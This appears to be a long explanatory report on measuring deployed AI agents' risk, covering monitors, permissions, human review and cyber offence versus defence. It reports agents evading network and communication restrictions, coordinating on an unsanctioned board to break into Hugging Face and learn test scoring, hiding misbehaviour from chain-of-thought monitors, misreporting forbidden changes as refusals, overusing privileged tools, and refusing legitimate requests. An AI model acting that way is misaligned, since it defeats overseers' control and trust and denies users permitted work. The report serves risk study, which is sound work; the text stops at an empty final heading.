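OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger comparison on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's replies at severity level 3 or above (0.063%), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). Less serious flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, although Astra searched for login credentials more often.

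Evaluation awareness makes this improvement harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Tool errors and other surprises may be one cause. A commenter on *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a forum post about the method, observed that in both real and simulated sessions, these surprises prompt models to mention being tested.

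OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better because it had noticed the test, but Astra may notice a test without writing that down. The monitor relies on the chain of thought, and the system card reports that Astra's reveals less about its misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's does. Some of the fall in flags may therefore be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

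Awareness of being tested could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In a separate test with simulated tools, AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when AISI made it more explicit that the internet was off limits. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes this, the result is much weaker evidence of real danger. AISI has not settled whether that is the case, but it notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

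## How do tools and permissions change the risk from the same model?

A system's permissions help determine which of its model's failures can do damage. Astra's attacks on outside targets depended on an apparent internet connection. Without one, the same model would have had nothing outside the exercise to attack.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares a chatbot with an agent that makes the same error. A user can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement. An agent with control of a financial account may act on the error in a way that is hard to reverse, and may repeat the action before anyone notices. An agent that reads web pages and emails is also exposed to prompt injection, and one with a lasting memory can carry bad information from one session into the next. Risk therefore depends on the configured system, which includes the model, its tools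 and whatever those tools can reach.

### Side effects of successful tasks

Most agent benchmarks check whether the requested result exists at the end. An agent can pass such a check and also change something nobody asked it to change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, which counts these extra changes in 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets.

Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program replays every change the agent made, checks whether the agent reached the goal, and separately flags any change that isn't on the list. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint. Four of the 11 models tested also commented on a linked internal ticket, which counts as an unauthorised change. Another 45 tasks are ambiguous, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The agent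 should ask which one the user means, and any change it makes before asking is a violation.

Each model attempted each task once. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome.

| Model | Goal met | Unauthorised write | Unauthorised write visible outside the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5 | 25.9 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6 | 23.9 | 10.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0 | 18.9 | 12.4 |
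| MiniMax M2.5 | 85.6 | 18.4 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.5 | 17.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 13.4 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5 | 12.4 | 6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0 | 12.4 | 6.5 |
| GLM-5 | 89.0 | 11.9 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| All models | 89.2 | 15.2 | 7.6 |

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met almost the same share of goals, but DeepSeek made unauthorised writes about three times as often. A risk estimate based on success rates alone would be nearly the same for both models.

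Of the runs the program counted as successful, 252 (12.8%) included an unauthorised write. Of these, 192 came from the ambiguous tasks, which set no goal, so the program counts every run on them as a success. On the clear tasks alone, the rate was 4.1%.

The rate also depends on how strictly one defines authorisation. The researchers rescored the same runs under three more permissive rules. Forgiving routine bookkeeping left the overall rate at 15.2%. Forgiving any extra change to an item the agent was already authorised to change lowered it to 13.3%, and counting only writes visible outside the workspace lowered it to 7.6%. The researchers did not change the agents' tools, so 7.6% is not the failure rate of an agent with narrower permissions. It may be the right figure for estimating the risk of a misdirected email, but it excludes harms such as the deletion of an internal record.

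People also disagree about what a request authorises. When three annotators judged 106 of the writes, they reached a clear majority on only 78, though that majority agreed with the program on 72 of those. SABench doesn't measure how much damage an unauthorised write would do, so its rates are only part of what a risk estimate needs.

Unauthorised writes were about twice as common in tasks with linked records (22.1%) or related items in several tools (21.0%) as in tasks with an isolated target (9.4%). Connected systems probably give an agent more opportunities to overreach, but the tasks differed in other ways too.

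### The same task with different tools

A more direct way to measure a permission's effect is to add or remove it while keeping the task the same. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Missing Boundary* with five models in simulated workplaces. One job was to sort a mailbox without deleting any messages. The agent had a working tool for the forbidden action in only half of the runs.

The researchers also varied whether the agent could still see the rule. During long tasks, software often replaces earlier text with a summary to save space, and the summary may keep the goal but omit a restriction. The table shows how often agents carried out a forbidden action, with 300 runs in each cell.

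| | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules still visible | 0% | 9.3% |
| Rules missing from the summary | 0% | 55.0% |

The zeros follow from the definition, since an agent cannot take an unavailable action. But they also show why removing a permission is more reliable than stating a rule, which works only if the model retains and follows it.

In ten more kinds of task, all with time pressure and the forbidden action available, the violation rate was 62% without the rules and 0% with them. Keeping the rules visible clearly helps, though the 9.3% in the first experiment shows that it isn't always enough. Ying and colleagues removed the rules from the summaries on purpose, so the 55% and 62% are not estimates for ordinary use. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, an analyst would also need to know how often real summaries omit a restriction.

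Agents also tend to use more power than a task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 tasks, each with six tools. Any of the six could complete the task, but three had broader powers than it needed. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database, which skips the usual checks. In more than 30% of their tasks, six models used an overly powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and below 10% for three others, including GPT-5.2.

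Temporary faults made agents more likely to use overly powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose one first in only five tasks, but turned to one in 35 tasks after two ordinary tools had failed. A test in which every tool works the first time would therefore understate how often agents use powerful tools in practice.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the tasks on eight models with each tool labelled by how powerful it was. The labels reduced the premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but most models still used them once the ordinary tools had failed. Adding an instruction to use the least powerful tool worked better, and in the best case raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Removing the powerful tools would have prevented their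 use entirely, and these tasks didn't require them, but some real jobs do.

### Read access

Tests that look only for unauthorised changes miss cases where an agent opens records it has no right to see. A company's agent usually has wider access than any one employee, so it has to work out what each person may ask of it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests this with 100 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair contain the same request, but the company's records permit it in only one. For example, when paying an invoice to a new recipient, the agent may open the confidential bank details only after checking that someone has verified the recipient. To pass, an agent has to complete the permitted task and avoid any violation in the other.

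GPT-6.2 Astra passed 59.8% of the pairs and Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%, but they failed in different ways. Neon never made a forbidden change, but it opened protected records too early in 34.3% of the tasks where the request was not permitted. Astra did this in 5.7% of those tasks and caused more serious violations in 2.0%. It also refused or put off 31.8% of the legitimate requests.

Which model does better depends on the data it can reach. On tasks that restricted what the agent could read, Astra passed 72.2% of pairs and Neon 10.3%. On the other tasks, Neon passed 94.8% and Astra 50.9%. A company choosing between them would need to know how much confidential material the agent could open, which can't be learned from a single overall score.

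Zhao and Lin used trial runs to make the 100 tasks harder, so these rates don't describe ordinary office work. In a separate set of tasks fixed in advance, they gave four models a checklist of the conditions to confirm. The models' success rates on tasks with restricted reading rose from 30.6–86.1% to 97.2–100%. The models could apply the rules, but without the checklist they often didn't look for them before opening a record.

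### Grading deployments by consequence

Several published schemes grade a deployment by what could happen if it fails. Syed and colleagues propose four tiers:

- **Critical:** irreversible harm, as in healthcare or critical infrastructure.
- **High:** serious but recoverable harm, as in managing financial accounts or deploying code.
- **Moderate:** limited consequences, as in scheduling or research assistance.
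- **Low:** output that people can easily verify, such as drafts that a person reviews.

Other schemes score permissions more directly. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) considers, among other things, how many systems an agent can reach, whether its actions can be undone and whether it controls other agents. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores impact from 1 for an agent that only retrieves information to 10 for one that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation. The manager of the relevant business assigns the score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) places a system in a higher tier if it acts more autonomously or works in a field such as aviation or biological design, even if it is no more capable.

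*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) defines five tiers of autonomy and separately notes factors such as data sensitivity and whether actions can be reversed. The tier describes the deployment, and a vendor's certificate alone can't establish it. A higher tier doesn't always mean more risk, since a fully autonomous system that reliably stops in a safe state may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable human fallback.

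In all five schemes, people assign the levels by judgement rather than by measuring the probability of failure. The levels can help a company decide where to be careful, but multiplying a level's number by a benchmark's failure rate would not give the expected harm.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) comes closer by measuring both how often agents cause damage and how severe it is. Khurdi gave nine models 20 simulated customer-service and IT tasks and ran each task 8 to 32 times, each time from a fresh copy of the database. A program compared the database before and after each run and assigned any damage a severity class, and a dollar value where the records contained prices.

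No task led to damage in every run. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in only one of the 20 tasks, and in five of its 32 runs on that task, so a single run of that task would have missed the problem 84% of the time. The measured probabilities apply to these simulated tasks, and the dollar values come from database entries, not actual losses.

Khurdi also separates two meanings of "irreversible". Some actions, such as deleting a record or sending a message, cannot be undone with the tools available. Others are easy to reverse but bypass a required approval, as when an agent makes a change before a review board has accepted it. Reversing the change later doesn't supply the missing approval. Grading tools only by whether their effects can be undone would miss this second kind.

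### The Hugging Face break-in

All these comparisons depend on evaluators knowing what an agent can reach. In July 2026, OpenAI was wrong about this while testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks. It had intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got past both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

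Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models or datasets on its platform.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Working together, they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. An estimate for a single agent without a network connection would therefore have described a much less dangerous system.

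The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

One OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, both earlier signs that the restrictions weren't working. But the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were. OpenAI unknowingly cleared the board and resumed testing, and the agents soon built another board.

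The models were also running without some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI later measured a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that it could fall more than a hundredfold when the same model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. But OpenAI designed the measurement after the incident, knowing what had gone wrong, so the reduction may be smaller for other kinds of failure.

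### What evaluators would need to report

For a success rate to be usable in a risk estimate, evaluators would have to publish which data the agent could read or change, which credentials and networks it could use, what it remembered between tasks, and whether it could contact other agents. They would also have to explain how they checked that the agent had no other access. Activity logs are the obvious evidence, but they may be incomplete. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, but its data still lacked a small part of the agents' communication.

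The report should distinguish limits that software enforces from rules that appear only in the agent's instructions. An analyst can then account separately for the chance that the agent forgets or ignores a rule and the chance that it breaks through a technical barrier.

Evaluators should report separate rates for unauthorised reads and unauthorised writes, along with how severe each action was and whether anyone could undo it. They should measure these rates from the system's state and logs, because an agent's own account can be false. Khurdi found that one family of models made a forbidden change while reporting that it had refused. Evaluators should also repeat each task enough times to detect damage that occurs only occasionally.

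Evaluators should rerun the same tasks with individual permissions added or removed. An analyst could then use the difference in failure rates to adjust a published result for a deployment with different access. Ying and colleagues made this comparison for one forbidden action at a time in a simulation, but a real agent may have dozens of permissions, and some may be dangerous only in combination.

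## How much risk does human review remove?

Human review can stop an agent's mistake before it takes effect, whatever the agent has permission to do. But it lowers risk only if the mistake reaches a reviewer who notices it. Review prevents little harm if a company sends its reviewers the wrong cases or if they approve nearly everything.

Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, has published a method for working out how much review a deployment needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY).

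### Reliability with a reviewer

In the version they tested, the AI system finishes each case and states how confident it is in its answer. If the confidence reaches a chosen threshold, the company accepts the answer, and otherwise a person reviews the case. The reliability of the whole arrangement is the share of cases that end with the right result:

reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Here *c* is the share of cases the company accepts without review, *a* is the share of those that the AI got right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end correctly. The cost also depends on *c*:

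cost per case = cost of running the AI + (1 − *c*) × cost of a review

The cheapest policy is therefore the one that reviews the fewest cases while still meeting the company's reliability target.

A threshold can look good on one set of cases by luck. To guard against this, Chatrath and colleagues split their cases in half. They choose the threshold on one half, aiming five percentage points above the target, and then apply it unchanged to the other half. The policy passes only if a lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability meets the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies passed this check, compared with 46% without the five-point margin.

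### The clinical-audit example

Their example uses 750 cases from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI systems audit hospital records. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system can answer yes or no, or call the case indeterminate because data are missing or the evidence is medically ambiguous.

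In a test of 16 systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review to meet a 76% target.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy on the half of cases with the highest confidence | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Cases reviewed for a 71% target | 12.5% (failed the check) | 12.0% |
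| Cases reviewed for a 76% target | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Cases reviewed for an 80% target | 59.2% | 41.6% |

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A standard measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a system is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give 0.5. Sonnet 5 scored 0.681 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.601, so reviewing Sonnet 5's least confident answers will catch a larger share of its mistakes than doing the same for GPT-5.4. Accuracy and AUROC were almost uncorrelated across all 16 systems, so accuracy scores are of very little use for predicting this ability.

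The confidence figures have to vary between cases, even if they are not accurate as probabilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different values, and it met the 76% target only when every case was reviewed. Qwen 3.7 Plus had a better AUROC than MiniMax M3 and the same accuracy, yet it needed 61.9% of cases reviewed, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because the nearest threshold it could use gave far more reliability than the target required. Review percentages at a single target are therefore a noisy way to compare systems. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 also changes considerably with the target.

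The share of cases that people must review also depends on the definition of success. If a right answer counts as a failure when the system took a prohibited shortcut to reach it, people must review 46.9% of cases for one system and 41.6% for the other to meet the 76% target.

### The assumed reviewer

Chatrath and colleagues assumed a 90% rate of correct outcomes for the cases that READY would have sent to a clinician. No clinician actually reviewed those cases. The answers accepted without review were right less than 90% of the time at every threshold, so overall accuracy could not exceed 90%, even if the company reviewed every case.

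To show how much the results depend on the assumed reviewer success rate, the researchers report a break-even value for each policy, the lowest rate at which it would still pass. For the 76% target, this was 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A company could measure its own reviewers' success rate and compare it with these values. The researchers also chose new thresholds assuming that reviewers succeed only 80% of the time. People then had to review 41.6% of cases for Sonnet 5, 68.8% for GPT-5.4 and every case for nine of the 16 systems.

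The assumption also implies that all reviewed cases are equally hard for people. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that cases the AI is unsure about may be harder than average. When pairs of clinicians independently judged 25 of the benchmark's cases, they agreed on 80% of the verdicts. At least one clinician must be wrong when two disagree, so their average accuracy was at most 90%. A 90% success rate therefore looks optimistic for the harder cases.

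Even the benchmark's correct answers are partly a matter of judgement, because most come from a majority vote of three AI models. In a separate sample, clinicians agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts but with only 18 of the 24 decided two to one. The clinicians worked from the models' reports instead of searching the records themselves, which probably raised the agreement.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

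Studies of reviewers usually measure a catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that people notice or correct. READY's success rate also counts cases where the AI was right and the reviewer left the answer alone. A reviewer who approved everything would catch no errors but would still have a success rate equal to the AI's accuracy on the reviewed cases. A low catch rate therefore doesn't directly contradict the assumed 90% success rate, but it means review adds little to what the AI achieves alone.

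Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short programming tasks in which an AI agent wrote the code. In two of each person's six tasks, the code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results.

Most of the misses happened despite some checking. Participants did extra checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of them the checks were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One billing program, for instance, ignored refunds. Testing a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should have been zero. In five other tasks, participants produced a result that revealed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

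In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they still rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the defects and the six beginners fixed 16.7%, but both groups were small. The share of defects fixed also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall figure reflects these particular defects more than code review in general.

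*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of real code changes, gives human reviewers a catch rate of 50%. This figure follows from the benchmark's design, which gives equal weight to bugs that people found before the code was merged into the project and bugs that came to light only afterwards. The best AI reviewer's results are more informative. People and AI reviewers evidently miss different bugs, since the AI found 64.2% of the later bugs but missed about a fifth of those that people had caught.

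Anthropic ran the largest study of agent actions. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before most actions by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

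Anthropic published this figure to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers on real projects may be more careful. Even so, the testers' catch rate is so low that an analyst should not assume a permission prompt will stop most dangerous actions.

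### Automation bias

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

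| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated, and nearly a third of its later suggestions were wrong, so these rates may not apply to a real product.

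A person who sees the AI's answer first may do worse than one who works alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy below what it was without advice. The article adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and that explanations from the AI don't reliably help. Both findings are a problem for READY, because many of the cases it sends to people are likely to be hard to verify. An organisation could ask reviewers to reach their own verdict before they see the AI's, but that would take more of their time.

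Evidence from real clinics is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the assessments from those of doctors who hadn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how often the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment, because the analysis compared their notes in general.

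### Approval in ordinary use

Outside experiments, people can also skip review. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

Users who did see prompts approved 97% of them. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. The difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few meaningful decisions than to a stream of small ones, although rejecting a plan may only mean preferring a different approach.

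Experience changes how people supervise an agent. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but people most often interrupted to supply technical details or corrections, or because the agent was slow or doing too much, so the interruption rate doesn't measure how many dangerous actions they stop.

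People were also less involved in complex tasks. Among actions taken through Anthropic's API, 87% of those in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Anthropic had Claude classify the actions and could not see any review its customers did afterwards, so the true figures may be higher.

### Fatigue and volume

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. In the experiment with paid testers, the catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

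Seeing the AI fail can restore reviewers' attention, though perhaps only briefly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed. They fixed it in one of 11 cases when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second group included only six people, so this result is tentative.

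The content of permission prompts matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give users enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a script may look routine whatever commands the script contains. The reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often review succeeds.

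READY's formula doesn't account for fatigue, because it uses the same success rate for reviewers however many cases they receive. If that rate falls as the workload grows, a lower confidence threshold with fewer reviews could be safer than calculated. Reviewing more cases could even make the system as a whole less reliable.

Chatrath and colleagues allow for replacing the assumption with measurements. Reviewers would handle the cases the policy sends them, and the analyst would count how many end correctly. If the success rate comes from a separate study, a cautious analyst would use the lower end of its confidence interval. Reviewers would need to be measured under a normal workload, with errors about as rare as in real use, because they may be unusually alert if they expect a test or see many mistakes. Planting an occasional known error among ordinary cases, as Anthropic did, is one practical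 way to do this.

Reliability also counts trivial and disastrous mistakes equally. The method lets a company set a separate limit on the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, but the clinical example doesn't set one. Such a limit would matter most for errors the AI makes with high confidence, because the company accepts those answers without human review.

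## How should defensive uses of the same capability be counted?

An AI model that can find flaws in software can help attackers break in, but it can also help maintainers fix the flaws. A high score at finding flaws is therefore evidence of both danger and protection, and the score alone doesn't show which will be larger.

How much defensive uses should count depends partly on who finds a flaw first. If attackers do, they can use it until somebody notices. Even if maintainers find it first, they still have to write a **patch**, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and users have to install it. Publishing a patch also alerts attackers to the flaw, so users who are slow to install the patch may be in more danger than before. Access to the model matters too, because a model that only defenders can use gives them time to fix flaws before attackers have the same ability.

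### Finding, exploiting and repairing flaws

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), one of the benchmarks that SaferAI uses as a risk indicator, measures attack and defence separately. It has three tasks for each of 40 flaws in 25 real software systems. Organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485 for these flaws. In the Detect task, an agent receives the code without a hint and has to find and demonstrate a flaw. In the Exploit task, it receives a description of a flaw and has to attack it. In the Patch task, it receives the same description and has to repair the flaw without breaking the software.

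With up to three attempts per task, OpenAI's Codex agent running the o3 model repaired 90% of the flaws and exploited 47.5%. It detected only 12.5%, the highest detection rate among the eight agents. Anthropic's Claude Code repaired 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. An agent that the researchers built around Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the most, at 67.5%.

The high repair scores don't show that defenders have the advantage. The Patch task starts after somebody else has found the flaw, and finding it was by far the hardest part. Some of the gap between repair and attack scores probably comes from the software around the models. Codex and Claude Code have special tools for editing code. The researchers' own agents lacked these tools, and they repaired 35–60% of the flaws and exploited 37.5–67.5%.

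BountyBench also expresses its results in dollars. The o3 agent's repairs correspond to $14,152 in rewards and its detections to $3,720. These amounts are what organisations paid people for reporting and fixing flaws, not the losses the repairs would prevent, so an analyst cannot subtract them from an estimate of expected harm.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger benchmark, makes a similar split, using 920 past flaws in 139 open-source projects. In one version, the agent receives an input that crashes the program and only has to repair the cause. In the other, it has to find a flaw, produce the crashing input itself and write the patch. The table shows success rates in per cent, with a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task. The first two models attempted an early set of 615 tasks, and the other three attempted all 920.

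| Model | Repaired a flaw it was shown | Found a flaw unaided | Found and repaired a flaw unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3 | 24.9 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6 | 29.6 | 22.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1 | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0 | 47.4 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

The newer models were only slightly better at repair but much better at discovery, the skill that attackers and defenders both need. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that *EVMBench*, a test on programs that run on blockchains, also identified discovery as the main bottleneck. But a crash falls far short of a working attack, so the CyberGym-E2E discovery figures do not measure how often a model could break into a system.

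Agents also often found a flaw other than the recorded one. GPT-5.4 found and repaired some flaw in 65.9% of the tasks, but its patch removed the recorded flaw in only 22.2%. A maintainer and an attacker who run the same model on the same program may therefore find different flaws, in which case the maintainer's repair won't stop the attack.

In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a defender's whole job. They planted flaws in real open-source projects and gave agents the code and a description of the threats to it, but not the number, type or location of the flaws. To pass, an agent had to block every attack in the test and keep the software working. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 67.1% of the time on a single attempt and solving 79.2% of the 250 tasks when given four attempts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 57.6% of the time at an average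 cost of $0.04 per attempt, which is cheap enough for a project to run it routinely.

A maintainer would not know which of these repairs had failed. An attacker can see when an attack works, but a patch that stops one version of an attack may leave others open. *PatchBench* (2026) raises the same concern about an older test of repair, on which GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks. That test checked each patch against a single attack. It also used public flaws, so the model may have remembered the original developers' patches.

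Shi and colleagues checked their results for signs of memorisation and found no significant difference between flaws disclosed before and after the models' training data ended. The rates were 19.4% before and 18.8% after for Claude Opus 4.5, and 21.7% before and 13.0% after for GPT-5.2. The gap for GPT-5.2 is larger but could still be due to chance.

### Restricted access and the HAWK withdrawal

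Anthropic initially gave only vetted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. This gives defenders a head start, but only until attackers obtain a model of similar ability, and it helps secure only the software that those organisations examine.

One result from Mythos Preview was almost purely defensive. The model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the result, according to PostQuantum.com.

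Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no users to protect and nothing to patch. If the same discovery had come a few years later, with HAWK built into products around the world, it could have been an emergency.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, defenders had to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that already ran some 70% of websites. According to Barnes's *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (2026), the security firm Calif audited PHP as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme and soon had a working attack. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two critical flaws that could let outsiders run their own code on a server.

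The PHP Foundation had known about one of the flaws since 2024 but stalled for months over the repair, according to Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026). Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (2026) explains that the bugs found in 2024 had seemed impossible to exploit. The AI-assisted audit was therefore valuable partly because it showed that a known bug was dangerous.

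Maintainers and large web hosts then spent months preparing, so that the hosts could install the patches before the public learned of the flaws. But EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that identifiers for the flaws leaked and the project brought the release forward to 21 October.

OpenAI, quoted in Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026), says advanced AI found the problem before attackers did. That may be true, but attackers were already trying to exploit it before the patches were public. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October and describes "mass activity" soon after the patches were released. Whittaker thinks the early attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

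Many attempts do not necessarily lead to many break-ins. SC Media UK reported on 26 October that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but that there was no known mass exploitation. Whittaker, who had expected a wave of hacking, wrote four days later that it had not come. He credits the advance work with the hosts, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Many servers remained unpatched.

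The emergency also caused disruption, because the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, later asked whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins can't settle that question, because nobody can observe how many there would have been without the precautions.

### The case that defenders gain more

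Maintainers can repair a flaw once and protect everyone who installs the patch. They can also get early access to the best models, as with Mythos Preview, and repairs now take little effort. Maintainers appear to be fixing flaws on a large scale. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Martin (2026) reported this on 3 November in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, and added that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

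Barron (2026) notes in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that many of the bugs people now report to PHP with AI's help are not security flaws, but that fixing them makes the software sturdier and prevents future reports.

### The case that attackers gain more

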